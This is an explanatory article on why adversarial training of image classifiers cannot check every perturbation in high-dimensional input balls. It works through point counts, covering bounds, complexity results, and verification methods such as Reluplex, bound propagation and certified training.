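# Why adversarial training cannot cover every perturbation around every data point in high dimensions

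## What is adversarial training meant to cover?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, in most research an image classifier, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. At each training step, a search looks for a slightly altered version of an example that the current model handles badly, and the model then learns from that version. The aim is a model that answers correctly at every point within a small distance of each example. The search visits only a tiny fraction of those points, so the difficulty is getting what the model learns from them to carry over to the rest.

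### The classifier and the ball

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes one score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The number d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, is the standard test dataset in this field. It has ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the model receives numbers between 0 and 1.

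A perturbation δ is a change to the input x, so that the model receives x + δ instead of x. To call a perturbation small, we need a measure of its length, called a norm. Two norms matter most here. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ball of radius ε around x contains every input x + δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the chosen norm.

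On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ ball usually has a radius of 8/255. If one pixel in a photograph of a frog has a red value of 120, that value can be anything from 112 to 128 inside the ball, while each of the other 3,071 values can also shift by up to 8 levels. A person would still see a frog, and adversarial training depends on this. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard for robust models, that the field picks its radii so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball.

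An adversarial example is a point inside the ball around a correctly classified input x where the model gives a wrong answer. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the model's answer changes, and r is the distance from x to that surface, measured in the same norm as the ball. A correctly classified x has an adversarial example if r is smaller than ε, and has none if r is larger. The size of random noise is denoted by s, which for Gaussian noise is the standard deviation in each of the input's d numbers.

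### From a regulariser to a min-max problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced both the term "adversarial examples" and the idea of training on them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation method to search for the smallest change that would push an image into a wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They also added such altered images to the training of a small network for handwritten digits, constantly replacing part of the pool with fresh ones. The gain they measured was in accuracy on ordinary digits, where test error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best conventional technique they cite for a network of that size.

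The earlier search for adversarial examples was too slow for routine use. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reduced it to a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every number in the input by ε in whichever direction raises the model's error. They gave clean and perturbed versions of each example equal weight in training. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, the error rate on adversarial examples of this kind fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The model became more resistant, though they tested it mainly against the one-step attack used in training.

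Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead from a statement of what a robust model should guarantee. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the average of a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly the model does on input x when the correct class is y. Their objective puts a worst case inside that average:

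$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation holds the model fixed and finds the highest loss anywhere in the ball around x, which is exactly the task facing an attacker who knows the model. 𝔼 denotes the average of that worst loss over examples, in principle the entire population of inputs the model might meet and in practice the training set. The outer minimisation then searches for the θ that makes this average as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues trace the form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions, which began in 1939, and point to two earlier papers that had applied versions of it to neural networks.

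Adversarial training is appealing because one number, the maximum loss over the ball around a data point, can show that the model is correct everywhere in that ball. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If its maximum over the ball is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability at every point in the ball, so the ball contains no adversarial examples.

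However, the number has to be the true maximum, which nobody can compute in general for a large network. Training instead uses the end point of a short search. For their CIFAR-10 model, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps along the slope of the loss from a random point in the ball, choosing a new starting point each time they reused an image. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) went through the training set 100 times with a ten-step search. Each training image therefore supplied 100 perturbed points to learn from, and the searches passed through roughly a thousand points per image, in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

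Learning from one point per ball has some theoretical justification. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation theory, implies that the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to θ can be computed at the worst point alone. If the search returned the true maximum, that training step could ignore the other points in the ball. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions fail here, because common network components are not smooth and the search returns only an approximate maximum. They defend the method empirically, noting that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. A falling loss does show that the model is learning to withstand the points the search returns, but it is much weaker evidence about the other points in the ball.

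### How it differs from data augmentation

Image classifiers had long trained on altered copies of their data, such as shifted, mirrored or cropped photographs, a practice called data augmentation. Adversarial training differs in how it produces the altered copies, though the two are similar enough that people sometimes treat them as one technique. Szegedy and colleagues criticized the usual deformations for following the same distribution throughout training, whatever the model has learned. In adversarial training, the altered points depend on the current weights θ. After an update, the search may end somewhere else in the ball, and a point that was useful for training earlier may have become easy to classify.

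Goodfellow and colleagues also note that shifted photographs are likely to occur in use, whereas adversarial perturbations are very unlikely to arise naturally and are included because they expose faults in the model. If the distinction is whether a perturbation depends on the model, random noise counts as augmentation even when every noisy copy lies inside the ball, because the noise is drawn independently of the model.

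The techniques can also be combined. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) cropped images or pasted parts of one into another, then trained adversarially on the results. This augmentation moves the centres of the balls, and the attack chooses a point within each.

### Three kinds of uncovered point

A model can reach a low adversarial training loss and still fail in three kinds of places, each corresponding to a different part of the objective.

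Adversarial training uses a search to approximate the maximum loss in each ball, so other points in the same ball can stay uncovered. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of test images correctly under the seven-step attack used in its training, but only 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same settings. Both tests used the same images, norm and radius, so for at least four images in every hundred, the longer search found an adversarial example that the shorter one had missed.

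Points near new data can stay uncovered because the average runs over a finite training set. A new photograph has its own ball, and the training balls may not contain the points in it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assume that natural inputs lie on a data manifold, a set of much lower dimension than d that curves through input space as a sheet of paper curves through a room. A robust model must be right everywhere within ε of the manifold, a region they call a tube. Training constrains the model only in balls around the sampled points, and they argue that these balls approximate the tube poorly.

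The same gap appears in practice as robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues describe how, late in training, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. The norm and radius are the same for both sets, so robustness within the balls around training images does not ensure robustness within the balls around other images.

The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε leaves some perturbations uncovered, and which ones depends on the norm. Two balls are common for CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with radius 8/255 and ℓ2 with radius 0.5, and neither contains the other. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ ball, but the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 ball but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ radius. Both balls also exclude many changes that a person would barely notice,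 such as a slight rotation.

Dai and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ2 perturbations of radius 0.5. Its accuracy was 69.7% under ℓ2 attack, 28.4% under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255, and 2.1% under a spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. Croce and colleagues, whose leaderboard ranks models by their robustness within ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls, call such robustness necessary but not sufficient.

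These gaps need different remedies. A perfect search would find every failure inside the training balls, but it would not address failures on new images or those caused by displaced pixels. More training data would add balls around more images, but they would all have the same shape, so the gap for displaced pixels would remain.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Croce and colleagues define ideal robust accuracy as the share of test inputs for which the model is correct at every point of the ball, but they note that computing it exactly is intractable in general. Researchers nearly always report the share of inputs classified correctly under a stated attack within a stated ball, and "robust accuracy" means that here. An attack can miss adversarial examples, but any it finds are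 real, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the ideal one. The share of correctly classified inputs that have a certificate, a proof that the ball around the input contains no adversarial example, is a lower bound.

A weak attack gives a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and for years researchers tested their own defences with attacks they chose themselves. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with nothing to tune, so that every model would face the same test. Two of the attacks follow the gradient of the loss and adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth is a random search that needs no gradient. An image counts as broken if any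 of the four succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of a publicly available version of the Mądry model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The clearest example of why the suite uses several attacks is a defence that kept 89.5% accuracy under the first attack but 0% under the second.

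AutoAttack still tests only a sample of the points in the ball. In its published settings, it takes at most 1,900 slope-following steps and 5,000 random-search queries per image. Croce and Hein offered it as the minimal test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. The leaderboard therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, each designed against a particular defence, and shows the lower figure when such an attack does better. Even so, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of its kind.

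Scores on this test have risen considerably since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, all tested at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. They average 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. So for about 18% of test images, that model classifies the original correctly but AutoAttack finds an adversarial example within 8/255 of it. For another 75%, AutoAttack found none.

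## How many points would have to be checked around one example?

The most direct way to show that a ball contains no adversarial example is to run the model on every input in it. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so the ball contains a finite number of inputs, which we can count.

### Counting the images in one ball

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, each stored value can stay put or shift by up to 8 levels either way, which makes 17 levels. The 3,072 values vary independently, so one ball can hold as many as

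$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$$

images. Values close to 0 or 255 have less room. In an entirely black image each value has only nine levels, from 0 to 8, but that still leaves about 10²⁹³¹ images. The model itself also accepts the numbers between these levels, so strictly speaking its ball contains infinitely many points, and the count covers only those that an ordinary image file can store.

A computer that had classified 10¹⁸ images a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, would have classified about 4 × 10³⁵ images. That is enough to check every point in the ball around an input of 28 numbers, and a colour patch of three by three pixels contains 27.

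Adversarial training would have to check every training image this way and repeat the checks after each update, because the model has changed. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a hundred passes through them in batches of 128 take about 39,000 updates. Multiplying by both numbers raises the total from 10³⁷⁸⁰ checks to roughly 10³⁷⁸⁹, so almost all of the difficulty comes from the number of points in a single ball.

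The number of points is far greater for larger images. Models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. The usual ℓ∞ radius there is 4/255, which allows only nine levels per value, so there are 9¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ points to check, or about 10 to the power 143,640.

Checking only the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where every value moves up or down by the full ε, does not help much. The ball is a box with 2ᵈ corners, which for CIFAR-10 means 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the worst point for a neural network need not be a corner. AI Village's *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples*, an introduction for hackers, makes the same argument with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose greyscale images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Flipping or keeping the lowest bit of each pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10²³⁶, and nobody could test even a decent fraction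 of them. The article compares perfect training to cracking thousands of random 20-character passwords, which greatly understates the difficulty because there are only about 10⁴⁰ such passwords.

The count falls sharply if the attacker may change only a few pixels, but it is still large. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) considers attackers who can set any t pixels of an MNIST image to any values. There are 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose four pixels and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose six, and each choice would need its own proof if checked separately. To cover many choices with each proof, the paper proves robustness for larger sets of pixels, selected so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them.

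### Covering the ball with smaller balls

The same way of reducing the number of checks might work for the ordinary ball. Two images that differ by one level in one pixel are nearly identical, so checking both seems unnecessary. If each check could give the answer for a small region around the checked point, a coarser set of points would be enough.

The covering number is the fewest balls of radius η needed to cover a larger set, here the ball of radius ε around one example. (Covering the data manifold with balls around training examples is a different problem.) In ℓ∞, the large ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, and the small balls are cubes with sides of length 2η. When ε/η is a whole number, exactly (ε/η)ᵈ small cubes fill the large one.

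In the ℓ∞ case, rounding makes the number of checks larger than this formula suggests. Any two corners of the box lie 2ε apart in at least one coordinate, so a cube with sides shorter than 2ε cannot contain both. For any η smaller than ε, even 0.99ε, the cover therefore needs at least one cube per corner, which on CIFAR-10 means about 10⁹²⁵ cubes, far too many to check. If η is at least ε, a single check at the centre covers the entire ball.

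Round balls do not fit together neatly, so for ℓ2 we have bounds instead of an exact count. Rinaldo and Choe (2016), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, give a short proof that works in any norm:

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right)^{d} \;\le\; N \;\le\; \left(1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\eta}\right)^{d}$$

where N is the covering number. The lower bound compares volumes. The small balls must have at least as much volume between them as the large one, and volume grows as the radius to the power d. For the upper bound, place points in the large ball one at a time, each more than η from all the others, until no more fit. Every location is now within η of a chosen point, because otherwise there would be room for another, so balls of radius η around the chosen points form a cover. Balls of half that radius around the same points do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius ε + η/2.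 Dividing the volumes gives the bound.

The table shows how the counts grow with d when ε = 8/255, first for all storable images and then for covers by balls of half or a tenth of the radius.

| Input dimension d | All 8-bit images, 17ᵈ | ℓ∞ cubes, η = ε/2 | ℓ∞ cubes, η = ε/10 | ℓ2 balls, η = ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 289 | 4 | 100 | 4 to 25 |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹² | 1,024 | 10¹⁰ | 1,024 to 9.8 million |
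| 784 (MNIST) | 10⁹⁶⁵ | 10²³⁶ | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 10²³⁶ to 10⁵⁴⁸ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10³⁷⁸⁰ | 10⁹²⁵ | 10³⁰⁷² | 10⁹²⁵ to 10²¹⁴⁷ |

A coarse cover helps greatly at d = 10, where it reduces the number of checks from two trillion to about a thousand. At d = 3,072 it removes nearly three thousand zeros from the count, but the task is still impossible. Larger balls do not make the ℓ2 case feasible either, because the volume bound still requires more than 10¹⁴⁰ of them with η = 0.9ε.

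### How far one check reaches

A cover is useful only if we have a limit on how fast the model's scores can change, because a correct answer at one point does not by itself imply anything about the points beside it.

Let m be the margin at a checked point, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is a number called a Lipschitz constant, not the loss L(θ, x, y). At distance t from the checked point, the margin is at least m − Lt, which is positive when t < m/L. One check therefore shows that the model classifies every point inside the ball of radius m/L correctly, so we can set η = m/L in the covering formulas.

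*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a method for neural networks. It lays a grid with spacing τ over the ball. The scores are the network's class probabilities, and each class has its own Lipschitz constant, so L is the sum of the constants for the two classes being compared. If the margins at the grid points are large enough for the spacing, no adversarial example can lie undetected between the grid points. The nearest adversarial example on the grid then gives r, the distance from x to the decision boundary, with a known maximum error.

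If the checked points form a grid with spacing τ, the farthest any point can be from the nearest checked point is τ/2 in ℓ∞ and √d·τ/2 in ℓ2. The ℓ2 distance grows with d because the centre of a grid cell gets farther from its corners. At d = 3,072, √d is about 55, so keeping every point within an ℓ2 distance η of a checked point requires a spacing of about η/28.

Suppose, using invented but plausible-looking numbers for CIFAR-10, that every checked point has a margin of 0.5 and L is 100 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each check then covers a radius of 0.005, while ε is about 0.031. Covering the box takes seven cubes along each side, or 7³⁰⁷² in total, which is about 10²⁵⁹⁶. If L were below 16, a single check at x would cover the whole ball. The number of checks is therefore extremely sensitive to L, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a tight value is difficult to estimate. Overestimating L by a factor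 of two halves the radius of each check and multiplies the number of checks by about 2ᵈ.

Choosing the points more cleverly can't avoid the exponential growth if the method knows only L and the values it observes. Nesterov (2012) proves this in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* for finding the minimum of a function over a box. Divide the box into equal cubes, and suppose every query returns the same value. If there are fewer queries than cubes, at least one cube contains no query, and the function could dip inside it as far as L allows without contradicting any observed value. If the function is a margin, the dip could take it below zero and create an adversarial example. The number of queries must therefore grow like (εL/m)ᵈ, and an even grid is the best strategy in the worst case.

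Software that relies on Lipschitz constants runs into this limit. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) introduced DeepGO, a tool whose performance does not depend on the size of the network. DeepGO uses L to compute lower bounds that converge to the true minimum when one input number varies, and it nests one such search inside another when several vary. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the tool can handle state-of-the-art networks but is limited by the number of input dimensions that vary. Wu and colleagues also avoid checking their whole grid. They treat the search as a game in which one player picks a part of the image and the other alters it, and they compute upper and lower bounds on r that tighten as the program runs.

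### From too many points to no coverage

Early critics of adversarial training argued that it fails simply because the input space is so large. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, reason that high-dimensional input spaces are generally considered infinite, so each model could have infinitely many adversarial examples. Because they class adversarial training as data augmentation, they conclude that it "cannot possibly hope to cover an infinite space". They add that a defender would have to repeat the training whenever a new adversarial example was found.

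The premise is nearly right, since replacing "infinite" with 10³⁷⁸⁰ for stored images makes no practical difference, but the inference is weaker. An interval on a line also contains infinitely many points, yet the rule "positive if x is above 3" classifies all of them, and we can verify it on the interval from 4 to 5 by checking that 4 is above 3. The conclusion would follow only if training on a point improved the model just at that point or in a tiny region around it. But an update changes parameters that the model uses for every input. Wang and colleagues conceded that adversarial training had proved effective against powerful, easily crafted adversarial examples, which would be hard to explain if training on one point didn't help at others.

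A linear classifier shows how completely the inference can fail. It computes one score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights and b is a constant, and it answers "positive" when the score is above zero. Take an input x from the positive class. A perturbation δ changes the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_d\delta_d$$

Each term involves only one number of the input, so an attacker can choose each δᵢ independently. The most damaging choice is −ε where the weight is positive and +ε where it is negative. The worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball is therefore −ε·sign(w), which is one of the ball's 2ᵈ corners, and a program can find it in one step from the signs of the weights. It lowers the score by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the negative class, the signs reverse.

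If f(x) is greater than ε‖w‖₁, the whole ball is safe, including the points between the stored levels. For example, if d = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and the weights average 0.01 in size, the score can fall by about 0.96. An input is then safe against all 10³⁷⁸⁰ images in its ball if it scores 1, but not if it scores 0.9. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, derive the worst perturbation for linear and logistic regression and confirm that it is ε times the sign of the loss gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method, which solves the inner maximisation exactly for these models.

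Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. For a linear model, the attack finds the worst allowed perturbation exactly, so complete checking was easy and 99% is the true worst-case error rate.

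Training can use the same shortcut. With the label y equal to +1 or −1, the worst-case loss of logistic regression over the ball is

$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\,f(x)\right)\right)$$

Minimising this expression trains the model against every point in every training ball without listing them. It does not guarantee a robust classifier, because there may be no linear rule that fits the data with enough margin. Goodfellow and colleagues note that when a model already underfits, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse. Checking more points would not fix this, because the failure comes from the limits of the model.

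The shortcut works for a linear model because the effect of changing one pixel does not depend on the other pixels. In a neural network, raising one pixel's value may switch on a unit that reverses the effect of another pixel, so the best sign for each δᵢ can depend on all the rest. No comparable formula is known for neural networks, and checking them exactly is intractable in general. The difficulty comes from how a network combines its inputs rather than from the number of points, since a linear model with the same input dimension has just as many.

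The number of points therefore rules out checking each one, but it doesn't rule out other methods. How well those work depends on the model's structure, and some networks have enough structure to exploit. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) compared exhaustive checking with calculating upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs. The inputs were sentences in which an attacker could replace symbols, so the number of variants grew exponentially with the number of replacements allowed. On a network trained with such bounds, the calculation verified nearly as many sentences as exhaustive checking did. It took two passes through the network per sentence, several orders of magnitude fewer than exhaustive checking needed.

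## Can a whole ball be checked without listing its points?

One formula gives a linear classifier's lowest score anywhere in the ball, so there is no need to list points. For many neural networks, the ball can be divided into a finite number of pieces, with the network linear on each one. Software can find the lowest score on each piece separately, but the large number of pieces makes this difficult.

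### Splitting the ball into on and off cases

The pieces come from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common component of neural networks. It takes a number z and outputs max(0, z), so it passes z along unchanged when z is positive (the unit is "on") and outputs 0 when z is negative (the unit is "off"). The rest of a basic ReLU network only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed weights, so once we know which units are on, every score is a linear function of the input. Finding a score's minimum over an ℓ∞ ball is then a linear program, the problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, which standard software solves quickly.

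A network with two inputs and two units is small enough to check by hand:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + 1.5$$

Suppose the network answers "positive" when y is above zero. At the input (1, 0), y is 1.5. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around that input, x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both stay between 0 and 2. Since neither is ever negative, both units output their inputs unchanged throughout the ball, and the formula simplifies to y = 2x₂ + 1.5. Its minimum is 0.5, at x₂ = −0.5. This calculation covers all of the infinitely many points in the ball, so the ball contains no adversarial example.

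With a radius of 0.6, the two sums run from −0.2 to 2.2. Each unit can now be on or off, which gives four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for y | Lowest y in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₂ + 1.5 | 0.3 |
| off | on | 1.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.3 |
| on | off | 1.5 + x₁ + x₂ | 2.3 |
| off | off | 1.5 | no such point |

The lowest value is 0.3, so this ball is safe too. Each further unit that can switch inside the ball doubles the number of cases, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that general-purpose solvers run into this growth in practice as well as in theory. The number of cases depends on how many units switch inside the ball, not on how many images it contains, so small balls are easier to check than large ones, and large networks are usually harder than small ones.

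Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, puts off splitting ReLUs into their on and off cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It represents each ReLU's input and output as two separate variables, and the search may temporarily break the rule that links them. It then repairs the broken pairs one by one and splits a ReLU only when the repairs are not enough, so many never need splitting. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex proved, for instance, that a network would always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was far enough away.

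In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report that Reluplex could take a few hours to check one data point on a network the size of ACAS Xu, and was infeasible even for a small classifier of handwritten digits.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

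*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extends this result to adversarial examples, and then to training. Let B be the ball of radius ε around an input x, and let f be the classifier.

| Task | What has to be true | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Find an adversarial example | there exists x′ in B with f(x′) ≠ f(x) | NP-complete |
| Rule one out | for all x′ in B, f(x′) = f(x) | coNP-complete |
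| Find robust parameters | there exists θ such that for all x′ in B, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

If an attacker finds an adversarial example x′, one run of the model confirms it, but no single point can prove that the ball contains none. Checking that the ball is free of adversarial examples is a problem in the class coNP, where a "no" answer has a short proof but a "yes" answer may not.

Training combines the two, since it asks whether there exist parameters θ that work at every point of the ball. Just checking proposed parameters is a coNP-complete problem. Such "exists, such that for all" questions belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. Researchers conjecture that the hardest problems in this class would stay hard even on a machine that could solve any NP problem in a single step. The result holds even for a single training input, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

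The proof for attacks turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a classifier. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "A or B or not C". Marro and Lombardi give the classifier one input number per variable and take ε = ½ around the point (½, …, ½), so the ball is the cube of all inputs between 0 and 1. A number above ½ stands for "true" and any other number for "false". ReLUs can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can check whether an input satisfies all the clauses. The network outputs class 0 at the centre. Elsewhere it outputs class 1 if the clauses hold and class 0 otherwise. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone with a fast, always-correct attack could solve 3SAT quickly.

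For training, the proof turns some of the puzzle's input variables into network parameters. The question is then whether some setting of the parameter variables makes the clauses fail for every setting of the remaining input variables. The proof restricts the parameters to zeros and ones. Without some restriction, training could set the last weights to zero, producing a network that is perfectly robust because it gives the same answer for every input.

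Approximate answers can be hard to guarantee too. Some programs certify a radius ρ no larger than the true distance r to the decision boundary. Weng and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, meaning that every NP problem has a fast method, no fast program of this kind can guarantee a ratio r/ρ below about ln n for every ReLU network with n units. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2. The theorem applies to distance in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and does not cover ℓ∞ or ℓ2.

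All these results are about the worst case. Assuming the usual conjectures, they rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they do not show that trained networks are among the difficult ones. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without regard to how likely such networks are to occur. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable at moderate size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test made up of 100 networks that encode random 3SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing programs solved all 100.

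Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between attacking and training is one reason researchers keep breaking published defences. The gap may contribute, but weak testing is a simpler explanation for many of those failures, since Croce and Hein measured lower accuracy than originally reported for nearly every defence they examined, just by running better attacks.

The gap also disappears if the defender checks each input as it arrives. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack does this by running an exact attack on the input and flagging it if any point within ε gets a different answer. Suppose an attacker moves x to a misclassified point x′ no more than ε away. Then x lies in the ball around x′ and gets a different answer, so the scheme flags x′. To cause an unflagged error, the attacker must go further than ε and find a point whose entire ball shares the wrong answer, which is again a Σ₂ᵖ-complete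 problem. The defender, however, must solve an NP-complete problem for every input the model receives. The scheme also flags every ordinary input within ε of the boundary, so it complements robust training but cannot replace it.

### Bounding the output

A program can avoid working through the on and off cases by bounding each unit's output. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with the range of each input number and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the margin's range is entirely above zero, the ball has a certificate.

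For the two-unit network at radius 0.5, the inputs to both units range from 0 to 2, and so do their outputs. The lowest conceivable y takes the smallest first term and the largest second term:

$$0 - 2 + 1.5 = -0.5$$

The true minimum is 0.5, so the point is robust even though interval arithmetic fails to certify it. The first unit outputs 0 only if x₁ is 0.5, and the second outputs 2 only if x₁ is 1.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, without using the fact that both receive the same x₁, so it combines two outputs that cannot occur together. It certifies only radii below 0.375, although the decision boundary is 0.75 away. A negative bound therefore neither rules out an adversarial example nor gives evidence of one.

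Linear bounds keep more of this information. They express each unit's limits as formulas in the inputs, so that terms can cancel. At radius 0.5 both units stay on, x₁ cancels, and the linear bound is exactly 0.5. A unit that might be on or off needs an approximation. If its input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, Weng and colleagues enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines:

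$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

At radius 0.6, l is −0.2 and u is 2.2. This gives a lower bound on y of about 0.22, close to the true 0.3, whereas intervals give −0.7. On small networks, Weng and colleagues certified radii that were a half to a third of the exact distances from Reluplex, and their method was more than 10,000 times faster. It handled networks with over 10,000 units in tens of seconds on a single processor core.

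The leading programs use branch and bound, which combines bounds with case splitting. They first bound the whole ball. If the result is inconclusive, they pick a unit that the bounds allow to be either on or off, split the ball into the part where it is on and the part where it is off, and bound each part again. They stop when they have proved every part safe or found a real adversarial example. Given unlimited time, the answer is exact. The running time is exponential in the worst case, but a good bound can settle an enormous number of cases without checking them individually.

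Another approach is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant L is known from the start, which gives the safe radius m/L directly. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 review, points out that a classifier with a known L can certify an input with one run of the model. In practice, it is hard to build such networks and to make the certified radii large enough to matter. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) restricts every layer so that it cannot increase distances, and scales such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. Its certificates hold for certain, unlike those from randomised smoothing, which hold only with high probability.

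Certificates of this type often apply to ℓ2 balls and may guarantee little for ℓ∞ balls. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 57.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network of this kind at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255, or about 0.28. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255, the same network correctly classifies 21.0% of images.

### Training on the bounds

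Ordinary adversarial training does not produce networks that are easy to verify. Certified training therefore puts the bound into the training objective. It computes the worst scores that the bound allows and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those scores. The true worst-case loss lies between the losses that the two methods use:

$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}}$$

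Adversarial training lowers the left side, and certified training lowers the right side. When the right side is small enough, it certifies the whole ball. The disadvantage of certified training is that the network must also avoid apparent errors that arise only because the bound is loose.

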